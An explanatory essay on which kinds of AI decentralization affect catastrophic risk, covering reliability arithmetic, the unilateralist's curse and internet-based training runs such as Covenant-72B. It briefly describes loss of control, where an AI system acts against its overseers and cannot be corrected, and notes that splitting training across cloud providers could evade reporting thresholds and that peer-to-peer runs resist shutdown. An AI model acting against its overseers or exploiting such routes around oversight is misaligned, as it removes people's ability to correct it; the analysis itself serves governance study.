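# Which Kind of Decentralization of AI Development Changes Catastrophic Risk

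## Four things that can be decentralized

A few organizations develop the most capable artificial intelligence. They buy or rent large numbers of specialized chips, use them to train a model, and decide who may use it and on what terms. Decentralizing AI development means distributing some part of this process among more people or organizations. Supporters hope this will keep any single company or government from gaining too much power. Critics fear it will also make dangerous abilities available to people whom nobody can supervise. The two sides are often talking about different parts of the process.

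Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. Engineers measure a training run's compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and the largest runs likely passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Training produces the model's weights, a file of learned numbers. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. The frontier is the set of the most capable models at a given time.

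Decentralizing AI development can mean spreading compute to more owners, spreading model weights to more owners, spreading the authority to start, release or stop a model, or increasing the number of organizations that build advanced models. Authority can spread while compute and weights stay where they are, and the number of organizations can grow or shrink for separate reasons. The first arguments among engineers over the word "decentralization" help show why these four need separate names.

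### From military networks to blockchains

In the early 1960s Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, was working for the US Air Force on a communications network whose several hundred stations could still reach one another after an enemy attack. *On Distributed Communications* (Baran 1964) starts with two pure forms. In a centralized network, or star, every station connects to one hub, so destroying the hub cuts off every station. In a distributed network, or mesh, each station connects to several neighbours, so messages can take another route. Real networks mixed the two, typically by joining small stars into a larger star with an extra link or two. Baran noted that people sometimes called this mixture "decentralized" because it did not always depend completely on a single point, though losing a few hubs could still wreck it. In Baran's scheme, "decentralized" therefore describes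 the intermediate design, and the robust design is called "distributed".

Baran also scored networks by the share of stations that survived an attack and stayed connected to the largest group of survivors. He tested this on a model grid of 324 stations. A network with just enough links to join every station has a redundancy level of one, and a network with twice as many links has a level of two. At a level of about three, the grid could take a very heavy attack and lose almost no stations beyond those destroyed directly, and further links added little protection.

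Half a century later, people in cryptocurrency adopted the vocabulary and muddled it. In a 2017 essay that FEE republished, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, complained about a three-part network diagram that was widely copied without explanation. One popular answer on an Ethereum forum had even swapped the labels "decentralized" and "distributed". Buterin proposed three separate axes instead, each with its own test.

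The architectural axis is how many physical computers a system has and how many can break down at once before it fails. The political axis is how many individuals or organizations ultimately control those computers. The logical axis is whether the system behaves like a single object or a swarm. A system is logically decentralized if it could be cut in half, users and providers together, and both halves would carry on as independent units. English meets this test, since two pairs of speakers need not agree on anything. Buterin classes a blockchain as logically centralized because its purpose is to keep a single record that everybody shares, but as architecturally and politically decentralized because no single machine can bring it down and no one person controls it. An ordinary corporation is centralized on all three axes.

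In *The Four Horsemen of Centralization*, an essay for the venture capital firm a16z, Yahya (2018) argued that "decentralization" should refer only to the political axis, meaning how far control rests with a large and representative base of independent people. Computer science, in Yahya's view, already has good words for the other axes, such as "redundant" or "fault tolerant" for a system with many machines and "unified" for a single shared record. The base should be large because a small group can collude or take bribes. Its members should be independent because a large group under the influence of one company amounts to one actor. It should also be representative because even independent controllers may want things that are bad for everyone else on the network.

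### What carries over to AI

Buterin's first two axes fit AI training rather well, and they separate two arrangements that policy debate often confuses. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) sorted training runs by the number of sites and the number of contributing parties. xAI trained Grok 3 alone at one site. OpenAI also trained GPT-4.5 alone, but across several data centres. Many contributors trained INTELLECT-1, a model with about 10 billion parameters, using chips on different continents connected at ordinary internet speeds. Kryś and colleagues call the OpenAI arrangement distributed training and the INTELLECT-1 arrangement decentralized training. (The fourth category, many parties at one site, had no real example.) Both arrangements use much the same techniques to reduce the data that distant machines exchange, which is one reason people confuse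 them.

GPT-4.5 is also the best example in support of Yahya's objection. Spreading out the machines gave nobody outside OpenAI any say over the model, so calling that decentralization would mislead most listeners. But the objection goes too far if it means that physical layout doesn't affect risk. Kryś and colleagues point out that a developer who wanted to avoid a regulatory threshold could split one training run among several cloud providers, so that none of them sees a workload large enough to report. This would make oversight harder without changing who controls the model.

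On the logical axis, training is centralized because the participating machines must keep merging their updates into one set of weights. If the network were split in half during training, it would produce two different models at best. A finished model is decentralized, like the English language, because people with separate copies can run and change them without coordinating.

The comparison with Baran's communications network starts to fail here, because the network's designer can add or remove nodes, while copies of an open-weight model only accumulate. If a bomb destroys a station in Baran's network, traffic goes around the gap and an engineer can build another. The nodes are interchangeable, and removing one makes the network slightly smaller. A company that regrets publishing its model's weights can delete its own copy and take down the download page, but neither step reaches the copies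 on other people's disks, so removing any one copy changes practically nothing.

A deeper mismatch is that the designers have different goals. Baran had an outside enemy and a network that its owners wanted to keep running above almost everything else. The people responsible for a dangerous AI system may instead want to shut it down. In the peer-to-peer training designs that Kryś and colleagues describe, a chip failure does not halt the run, because the remaining machines reorganize themselves and accept a replacement. Baran wanted this resilience, but it is a problem for anyone who has to shut the model down.

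So it makes little sense to ask only whether an AI project is decentralized. Szeląg, Abadi and Naseri (2026), in *Defining Decentralization*, reviewed the technical literature and found no agreed definition. Their running example is federated learning, a method in which many devices train on their own private data and send updates to a central server. Machine-learning researchers widely call it decentralized because the data stay on the devices. Baran would have classified it as a star, or centralized network, because every device connects to one server. Szeląg and colleagues recommend always specifying what is spread out and with respect to whose ownership or authority. In federated learning, data can be decentralized with respect to ownership while a single server controls what happens to every update.

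### The four kinds and how to measure them

Compute is decentralized when many independent owners hold it. One measure is the smallest number of owners who together hold nine-tenths of the machines that can train a frontier model. Counted by country, that number is about two, since The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel* (2026) puts two countries' share of the compute behind the leading AI systems at roughly 90%. Counting companies would give a different figure. Concentration also matters to regulators because few firms supply the chips, and outsiders can detect large stocks of them, count them and deny access to them. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) presents decentralized training as a direct attack on that bottleneck.

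How decentralized a model's weights are depends on how many parties hold a copy that they can run and alter without anyone's permission. Paying customers of a chatbot do not count, because the company can cut them off. A closed model should have only one such holder, or a handful if the developer lets trusted partners host it. An open-weight model can have any number of holders, and no one knows how many there are.

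Decision authority is the power to start, release, restrict or stop a model, whoever owns the machines. One way to measure how widely it is shared is to count the parties who would have to agree to stop the model. Blockchain researchers have a related measure, the Nakamoto coefficient, which Szeląg and colleagues describe as the smallest number of entities whose compromise would give someone control of the network. One number is not quite enough for AI, though, because two ways of sharing authority among five people can have nearly opposite effects on a dangerous model. Any one of them can prevent its release if all five must sign, but any one can release it if each may act alone.

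The last kind concerns development organizations, meaning companies, state projects or networks that train their own advanced models. One can count them by asking how many could still train a frontier model if all the others closed tomorrow. A start-up that adapts somebody else's published weights does not raise this count, nor does a frontier company that opens a second laboratory.

Classifying real arrangements shows the differences. In the table, GPT-4.5 is the example of a company training across its own sites, and INTELLECT-1 is the example of a volunteer network. Covenant-72B is a later volunteer network.

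| Case | Compute | Weights | Decision authority | Development organizations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company trains across several of its own sites | Many sites, one owner | One holder | One company | No change |
| A company publishes its weights | One owner for training; anyone with suitable hardware for running | Everyone who downloads them | The company until release; afterwards each holder for its own copy | No change at the frontier by that act alone |
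| A volunteer network trains a model together | Many sites, many owners | Contributors who host a full copy, and the public if the network publishes | A coordinator in most designs; possibly nobody in a pure peer-to-peer one | One more, with many members |

Publishing weights, the middle row, is unusual because it spreads them more widely than anything else could, yet a single company usually makes the decision without needing anyone else's approval. It also leaves much of the compute where it was, since running an open-weight model on a large scale still takes specialized chips, mostly in big data centres and at a cost most people can't afford. Kryś and colleagues therefore argue that a release does not amount to spreading capabilities on a large scale, and that hardware remains a point of intervention. This fairly corrects the claim that nothing can be done once the weights are out, but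 how reassuring it is depends on how much harm someone could do with a model that runs on a few machines.

Most designs for volunteer training networks keep either a central server that merges the updates or an organization that assigns work and monitors the machines. As of mid-2025, no training protocol was fully decentralized, though some developers were aiming for that. Until one is, someone in a single office may be able to shut down a network whose owners are spread around the world.

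### Concentrated in what sense

Writers on AI risk have had the same trouble with the word "concentrated". The AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed a spectrum of takeoffs, where takeoff is the period in which AI capabilities rise rapidly past the human level. The spectrum runs from a concentrated takeoff, inside one organization in one country, to a distributed takeoff that involves many organizations and countries. Ngo prefers this to the older argument over whether takeoff will be fast or slow.

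Barnett (2024), in *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, agreed that concentration was important but argued that it was several variables. A few companies may develop the models and license them to many service providers, or to hardly any. Even if few companies develop and host the models, billions of users may still control them, in the sense of telling them what to do from day to day. Barnett read the evidence in 2024 as showing that development was concentrating, service provision probably was too, and control remained diffuse. In that situation, two people could correctly call AI highly concentrated and highly decentralized if one meant development and the other meant control.

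Barnett applies this to the common fear that all the world's powerful AI systems might act together towards a single goal and seize control. Barnett argues that this would require control over the systems to be unified, and that having few developers does not by itself unify it, so long as users keep giving the systems different tasks.

In the comments under *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”*, a reader argued that the three dimensions form a chain of dependency, because whoever dominates development or hosting can cut off everyone else at a critical moment, and probably would during a takeoff. Barnett replied that Amazon owns its cloud servers but lets customers decide what the servers do because it needs their money, and that contracts and law could protect users in a similar way. Barnett also granted that someone else might turn out to have had control all along, such as a government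 that could nationalize AI whenever it chose, but treated this as a factual mistake about who has control, not a flaw in the categories.

Barnett's argument is a good reason to treat everyday use and decision authority as separate categories. A person who can give a chatbot any task but cannot stop the company from withdrawing it has extensive use of the chatbot without decision authority. The argument is less convincing as reassurance about risk, because the reader is worried about the point at which a company might no longer need its customers. It also assumes that users' instructions determine what the systems do, which is in doubt if the systems share a hidden flaw.

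### Four routes to catastrophe

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control over AI, or an irreversible seizure of power. Arguments over decentralization often involve four routes to such harm.

Misuse is people deliberately using AI to cause harm, for example to develop a biological weapon or attack a power grid. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reports that several companies released new models with added safeguards in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models might meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

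Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its overseers' intentions and they cannot correct it. It does not require ill intent from anyone. Bengio and colleagues class it as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability. This is accurate but may understate the difference between the two, since operators can still switch off an unreliable system.

Racing makes the other dangers worse. When several developers compete, one that stops to test its model may fall behind one that does not, so each has a reason to cut corners that it would not have alone. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts by the Delphi method, which polls a panel over several rounds. Participants put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from competitive dynamics and from failures of governance at 14 to 17% under business as usual. Even assuming pragmatic countermeasures,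 they put the chance above 10% for weapons and cyberattacks, and also for the centralization of power. These estimates are opinions, and nobody has a track record of forecasting such events, but they suggest that experts take seriously both the danger of spreading control of AI too widely and the danger of concentrating it too much.

Power concentration is the danger that a small group gains control that others can no longer check. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) stresses that this can happen with AI that works exactly as its operators intend. The paper also cautions that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe. One has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why courts, elections, competitors and other means of correction fail to stop it. The paper does not assume that wide diffusion is safe either, since it leaves open whether anyone could still monitor and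 govern the most powerful capabilities.

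## How the number of independent actors changes the odds of disaster

More independent actors can make a disaster more likely if one failure is enough to cause it, or less likely if every safeguard has to fail first. Reliability engineers use a different formula for each case. Most arguments about decentralizing AI assume one of the two.

### When one failure is enough and when all must fail

Suppose that each of n developers has the same chance p of causing a catastrophe over some period, and that these chances are independent, so one developer's accident doesn't change the odds of another's. The probability that all of them get through the period safely is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the risk of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 2%, the risk is 2% with one developer, 9.6% with five and 64% with fifty. (The 2% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real figure.) While the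 total risk is small, it stays close to n times p, so doubling the number of developers nearly doubles the risk.

Repeating a risk raises the odds of disaster just as adding developers does. In *Binomial Distribution And The “k-out-of-n” Case*, a short NASA guide, Adams calculates that a vehicle with a 1 in 400 chance of failing on each mission has a 78% chance of completing 100 missions without a failure. Similarly, one developer that runs a 2% risk every year for fifty years has the same 64% chance of causing a disaster as fifty developers that each run that risk for one year. Having only one developer makes the risk accumulate more slowly, but it still accumulates for as long as the yearly risk recurs.

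A parallel system fails only if all its parts fail. If each of its n parts fails independently with probability p, the system fails with probability pⁿ. Three checkers who each miss a fault 10% of the time will all miss it only 0.1% of the time if their mistakes are independent. A fourth checker would reduce that to 0.01%.

The same organizations can be in series for one danger and in parallel for another. Five companies that each store a copy of a dangerous model are in series against theft, because a thief needs to break into only one. If the five also test one another's models, and any of them can block a release, they are in parallel against an undetected fault, because all five would have to miss it. A sixth company that does both makes theft more likely and a missed fault less likely.

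Many arrangements lie between these extremes and work if at least k of their n parts work. If each part works with probability s, the chance that the whole arrangement works is the sum, for every i from k to n, of C(n, i) × sⁱ × (1 − s)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i parts out of n. Adams gives the results for three units that each work 90% of the time. The system works 99.9% of the time if it needs only one unit, 97.2% if it needs two and 72.9% if it needs all three.

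A voting rule for releasing AI models is a k-of-n system that can go wrong in two ways. Suppose each of five people, independently of the others, approves a dangerous release 10% of the time and refuses a safe one 10% of the time.

| Rule for release | Dangerous release goes ahead | Safe release does not |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five may release | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of the five must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
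| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

Majority voting is the obvious choice if releasing a dangerous model is about as bad as blocking a safe one. If a dangerous release is irreversible and a delay is only expensive, it may be worth requiring unanimous approval for release, even though this blocks many safe models. But unanimity is a poor rule for shutting down a running model. If all five actors must agree to stop a dangerous model, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, it stays on in 41% of cases.

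### When the failures are not independent

In a common-cause failure, one fault makes several supposedly independent parts fail together. Suppose a fifth of each of the three checkers' failures come from a cause that affects all three, such as a flawed test they all use. This shared cause makes all three fail together 2% of the time. The remaining failures, 8% for each checker, still coincide by chance about 0.05% of the time. The total is about 2%, twenty times the 0.1% expected if the failures were independent. Even ten checkers would all fail together about 2% of the time, because adding checkers doesn't make the shared cause less likely.

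Much less sharing than this can do damage. If only 1% of each checker's failures were shared, all three would still miss a fault 0.2% of the time, double the independent figure. One percent is realistic for good engineering. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses records from commercial nuclear power plants to estimate what share of failure events disable more than one redundant component. For pairs of motor-driven pumps that fail to start, the share is about 1.1% overall, but about 3.5% when the cause is environmental, such as heat or debris.

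The number of these events at the plants fell from 164 in 1997–2001 to 13 in 2017–2020, and Ma and colleagues warn that the lack of data will make the estimates harder to produce. Equally good estimates for AI safeguards would require a long record of failures.

In a series system, by contrast, a common cause lowers the chance of at least one accident. If five developers each have a 2% chance of an accident, the chance of at least one is 9.6% when their accidents are independent, but only 2% when they would all occur on the same occasions. Any accident would then happen at all five developers at once.

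In software engineering, N-version programming tries to avoid common causes of failure by having people work separately. Several teams write the same program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and the majority's output is used. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and all 27 were then run on the same million tests.

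Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults that the researchers found involved more than one program. Four programmers had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but sometimes false on a computer with limited precision. Others had overlooked one of the ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. Programs from different universities shared faults, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer in the group had several of the shared faults. Capable people probably made mistakes in the same places because those parts of the problem were hard.

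Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had tested only one application and had not proved the method useless. Their data partly support redundancy. Since no more than eight of the 27 versions ever failed together, a vote among all 27 would have given the right answer on all million tests. But the data contradicted the prediction of how reliable a small set of versions would be. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment anyway, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses some of them of misdescribing it. Language models can now write programs cheaply, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are again experimenting with many versions, though the errors of different language models may coincide too.

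More generally, testing cannot establish independence where it matters most. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no practical experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs. If two safeguards are supposed to fail together once in a billion trials, checking this takes billions of trials. Butler and Finelli also reject treating independence as an axiom, because the informal arguments for it are too weak. So a claim that several safeguards together make a catastrophe nearly impossible usually rests on somebody's judgement that the safeguards have nothing important in common.

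### When some members lie

So far, a failed checker has only missed something. A member of a group may also tell different things to different colleagues, because of a malfunction or on purpose. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) asked how many honest members a group needs to cope with this. Generals camped around a city must agree by messenger on whether to attack, but some of them are traitors. The loyal generals must all adopt the same plan, and a few traitors must not be able to push them into a bad one. A group with f traitors needs at least 3f + 1 members in total, so four generals can cope with one traitor among them, and seven with two.

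Three generals cannot guarantee agreement if even one is a traitor. Suppose the commander tells a lieutenant to attack, but the other lieutenant reports that the commander told him to retreat. The first lieutenant cannot tell which of them is lying. Because the commander may be loyal, he has to obey and attack. By the same reasoning, a lieutenant ordered to retreat must retreat, so a treacherous commander can send two loyal lieutenants in opposite directions. The same limit applies to 3f generals with f traitors. If a method worked for them, three generals could solve their own problem by each playing the parts of f generals, which is impossible.

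A fourth general breaks the deadlock, because the three lieutenants can tell one another what they heard and go with the majority.

The bound assumes that traitors can do anything, including work together. It also assumes that loyal members follow the procedure exactly, messages arrive unaltered, receivers know who sent each one, and missing messages can be detected. It applies only when senders fully control the content of their messages. If members sign their messages with unforgeable signatures, a liar's contradictory orders can be used to prove the lie, and Lamport and colleagues show that the loyal members can then agree however many traitors there are.

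The bound limits how many members may be faulty, so it has to be combined with the k-of-n formula to give odds. If each member independently has a 10% chance of being corrupt, a group of four has more corrupt members than it can handle about 5% of the time, and a group of seven about 2.6%. Nearly doubling the membership only roughly halves the risk, and even that improvement disappears if one bribe or one software flaw can compromise three of the seven. These odds also leave out the possibility that honest members agree on a bad decision.

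### The unilateralist's curse

A group of honest, well-meaning people can still cause harm if each member can act alone. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which everyone wants the common good and any one person can take a step that affects everyone else. One of their examples is a scientist deciding whether to publish a dangerous discovery. The step has a true value V, which is positive if it would do good and negative if it would do harm. Nobody knows V, so each person estimates it with a random error and acts if the estimate is above zero.

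Suppose V is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A person then acts only if they overestimate the value by more than 1, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that everyone in a group of n refrains is 0.84ⁿ, so the chance that somebody acts is 1 − 0.84ⁿ. That gives 16% for one person, 58% for five and 92.5% for fifteen. This is the series formula again, with an honest misjudgement in place of an accident. The group is biased towards acting even though no member is, because the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate, not the average one. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from a similar problem in auctions, the "winner's curse", in which the highest bidder has probably paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

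The unilateralist's curse is worst when nobody can undo the action. In 1859 the livestock farmer Thomas Austin had one or two dozen rabbits brought to Australia, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom and colleagues offer several remedies. The simplest is for people to share their information and reasoning before anyone acts, although they may still disagree, and sometimes the information itself is dangerous. Another is for each person to require stronger evidence before acting, because the others' restraint suggests that the person about to act has estimated too high. In a version of the model where true values cluster around zero, the best policy for four people is to act only on an estimate above 1. For a step worth −1, this cuts the chance that one of the four acts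 from about 50% to 9%. For a step worth +1, somebody still acts 94% of the time.

People can also defer to the group about what to do without changing their minds, a policy the paper sums up as "comply in action, defy in thought." If only the tallest person may decide, the chance of a harmful act falls back to 16% however large the group is. A majority vote among five lowers it to about 3%. American microbiologists deferred in this way in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. The pause held until participants at the Asilomar conference agreed on guidelines in February 1975. Deciding who should vote is hard. If only those able to act may vote, the electorate leaves out everyone who thought the step was a bad idea and never acquired the means. It may also include someone who intends to go ahead whatever the result.

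Critics think people exaggerate the curse. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that it doesn't afflict everyone who can act alone, because people who know about it can adjust for it. They can do so, however, only if they recognize the situation and have some idea of how many others are in it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further in defending acting alone, and observes that people like to cite the curse when they want to stop somebody else from acting. Bostrom and colleagues themselves cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers when most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. They grant that lone dissenters may have done more good than harm through history, perhaps because most people were too deferential for other reasons. If so, the case for deferring depends on whether a given field is already too cautious or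 not cautious enough.

The same model applies when any one member can block a step, except that the decision then follows the most pessimistic estimate. If the step is worth +1, five people with the same distribution of errors will block it 58% of the time. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council are in this position whenever they vote on a substantive resolution, although some of their vetoes reflect national interests rather than mistakes about the common good. Giving more people a veto over AI releases therefore blocks both harmful releases and good ones, and giving more people a veto over safety rules has much the same effect on the rules.

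### How much care people choose to take

All the formulas above treat each member's reliability as a given, but people choose how careful to be, partly in response to what others do. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, studied this choice for public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they contributed. With a weakest-link good, everybody gets the level of the smallest contribution. If several laboratories hold the same secret, for instance, the secret is only as safe as it is at the most careless one. With a best-shot good, everybody gets the level of the largest contribution, as when one laboratory finds a safety method that all the others can copy. The first resembles a series system and the second a parallel one. (There are intermediate cases too, which Hirshleifer (1985), in a correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot*, describes by giving the smaller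 contributions more weight than the larger ones.)

Hirshleifer found that voluntary contributions fall short much less with weakest-link goods than in the ordinary case, where contributions add up, and more with best-shot goods. Anyone who slacks off in a weakest-link group lowers the result for everyone, including himself, but a member of a best-shot group may lose nothing by letting someone else do the work. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had people play such games one after another and found the predicted pattern.

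This is encouraging for weakest-link problems, but only if the members are alike. Varian applied the same ideas to computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. A weakest-link group of any size settles on the right amount of effort when its members all have the same costs and benefits. When their costs differ, the member with the highest costs sets the level for everyone, and a larger group is more likely to include a member with very high costs. Varian finds that making members pay for the damage they cause is not generally enough to fix this, and that the law also needs a fixed standard of care. In a best-shot system, only the member with the most to gain relative to the cost makes any effort.

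Free riding can make a group of checkers less reliable than expected, even when no common cause makes them fail together. If three diligent checkers each miss 10% of faults, all three miss the same fault 0.1% of the time. If each relaxes because the other two are there and misses 30% instead, that rises to 2.7%, which is 27 times higher but still lower than the 10% that one diligent checker would miss.

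### Where the arithmetic stops

So each developer's risk, p, can depend on the number of developers, n, and in the series case this can overturn the result. If the number of developers rises from one to five and racing doubles each one's risk from 2% to 4%, the total risk is 18.5%, rather than the 9.6% it would be if each one's risk had stayed at 2%. If instead the five learn from one another's near misses and each one's risk drops to 0.4%, the total stays at about 2%. Knowing the number of developers is not enough to tell which of these is happening.

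Developers also differ in how much risk they pose. If four careful developers each have a risk of 0.5% and a reckless one has a risk of 8%, the total risk is 9.8%, almost the same as for five developers at 2% each. Removing the reckless one lowers the total to 2%, while removing a careful one leaves it above 9%. A policy that reduces the number of developers could therefore lower the risk a great deal or hardly at all, depending on which ones it drives out.

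Finally, the formulas give only the chance that a failure happens, not how much harm it does. Suppose that fifty small developers and one giant developer each run a 2% risk of an accident, and that a small developer's accident would do a fiftieth of the damage of the giant's. The chance of at least one accident among the small developers is 64%, against 2% for the giant, but the average damage is the same. Whether a smaller developer's accident would do less damage depends on the danger. An accident with a weak system may stay local, and others may be able to contain it, but an engineered pandemic can spread from a single release, however small the laboratory.

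## Spreading computing power over many sites and owners

The number of independent developers possible depends partly on who can gather and connect enough chips. Until recently, training a large model required nearly all the chips to be in one place, joined by very fast private links. Newer training methods have loosened that requirement, both for distributed training by one company and for decentralized training by many owners.

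### Why ordinary training needs fast links

Training a language model means repeating one step hundreds of thousands of times. The model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in a large batch of text. Software then calculates the gradient, adjusts all the model's weights slightly, and goes on to the next batch. The gradient is a list with one number per weight, which shows how to change that weight to improve the predictions.

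Training a large model on a single chip would take far too long, so engineers put copies of the model on many groups of chips and divide each batch of text among them. Each group calculates a gradient from its share, and all the groups average their gradients before taking the next step so that the copies stay identical. Large models also don't fit in one chip's memory, so engineers split each copy across several chips, which have to exchange intermediate results within every step.

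Chips in the same server can exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second, and chips in different servers tens of gigabytes, according to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*. Internet links carry hundreds of megabits per second, about a thousand times less than the links between servers. Signals also take tens or hundreds of milliseconds to cross the internet, compared with a few millionths of a second inside a data centre.

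Because every group waits for all the others, one broken chip can stop the whole run. Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,384 chips and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Meta could restart from a saved copy each time because it had spare machines and the other machines stayed available. A network of volunteers whose machines join and leave without notice would spend most of its time restarting.

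Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long communication would take if the ordinary training method were used over home connections. Its example is a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, trained over connections that upload 60 megabits per second. At each step, participants must send and receive 671 billion 32-bit numbers, which takes about eight days. Over some 235,000 steps, communication alone would take 5,000 years. Keeping each exchange under ten minutes would limit the model to about 600 million weights.

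### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic

In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which lets each participant train alone for a while and then share only the net result. Covenant-72B, a training run over the internet, used a later variant called SparseLoCo, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe in detail in *Covenant-72B*.

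Every participant starts a round with the same weights, θ. Participant r trains its own copy on its own share of the data for H ordinary steps, known as local steps, and ends with slightly different weights, θᵣ. It then calculates the difference Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ, which engineers call a pseudo-gradient because it is used like a gradient but sums up H steps instead of one.

A pseudo-gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights, so the participant compresses it before sending it, keeping only the largest entries and rounding them to a few bits. The participant stores what it left out and adds most of that to the next round's pseudo-gradient, so that small changes are eventually sent.

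Finally, the participants average the compressed pseudo-gradients and update the shared weights to θ − α × (the average), where α sets the step size. Suppose a weight starts at 1.00, and one participant ends at 0.90 and another at 0.80. Their pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.20, which average 0.15. If α is 1, both begin the next round at 0.85.

DiLoCo found that participants could take up to 500 local steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance. This cuts traffic 500-fold, but that would only reduce Epoch AI's 5,000 years to ten, so compression matters as well. Lidin and colleagues divided the pseudo-gradient into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent the 64 largest from each, using 2 bits for the value and 12 for the position. Each block then takes 896 bits instead of 131,072, or 146 times less. With 30 local steps per round, they sent about 4,400 times less data than they would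 have by sending a full gradient at every step.

Training this way wastes some of the computation. Copies of the model that train separately move in different directions, and their average may be worse than any of them. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, compares this to two hikers walking down parallel valleys, where the point halfway between them may be on the hill. Epoch AI reports that going from one participant to eight reduces performance as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, a network of 10,000 participants would need about six times as much compute as a data centre to train an equally good model. This is a long extrapolation, since the experiments Rahman used for similar estimates had at most 16 copies.

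### Covenant-72B and its successors

In March 2026, the start-up Covenant AI finished training Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters (weights), on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The run used Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people in its own currency for AI work. Anyone could join the run without approval, but Covenant AI expected each participant to provide at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which are expensive data-centre hardware.

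At least 70 participants contributed at some point. Each round allowed up to 20 and averaged 16.9. In each round, they trained for 20 minutes and then exchanged results for about 70 seconds, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time. In INTELLECT-1, the earlier run over the internet, which trained a model about a seventh of the size, the chips were busy about 82% of the time.

Since strangers could join, Covenant AI also needed a way to catch people who sent useless work or copied others. A program called a validator tested contributions on small samples of text to see whether each one improved the model. It gave a negative score to participants whose contributions helped more with random text than with the text they had been assigned. It then chose which contributions to include. On average 24.4 participants were active, more than the run could use, so a replacement was usually available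 when somebody left.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, the finished model scored 67.1%, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, a model of similar size trained in the ordinary way. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, it scored 80.6%, below Llama 2's 84.3%. Lidin and colleagues point out that Llama 2 was trained on nearly twice as much text, and that the comparison is not fully controlled because the data and training recipes differed. The scores are good evidence that training over the internet works at this size, but Llama 2 dates from 2023, and a model that matches it in 2026 is far behind the frontier.

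The model's size and the amount of text give an estimate of the compute. Predicting one token takes about two operations per weight, and calculating the gradient takes about four more, so the total is 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion, or about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, matching Rahman's figure. The table compares this with other runs. Its totals for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are Epoch AI estimates that Rahman cites. Its total for xAI's Grok 4 follows from a comparison in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, which calls Grok 4's run the largest up to that point in 2025.

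| Run | Who took part | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orion-100B | One developer using 48 scattered chips | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 1/700 |
| Pluralis-8B | 330 contributed machines | 2.6 × 10²² | 1/19 |
| INTELLECT-1 | Up to 14 approved participants at a time | 6 × 10²² | 1/8 |
| Covenant-72B | At least 70 participants | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1 |
| GPT-4 | One company | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 44 times |
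| GPT-5 | One company | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 140 times |
| Grok 4 | One company | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1,000 times |

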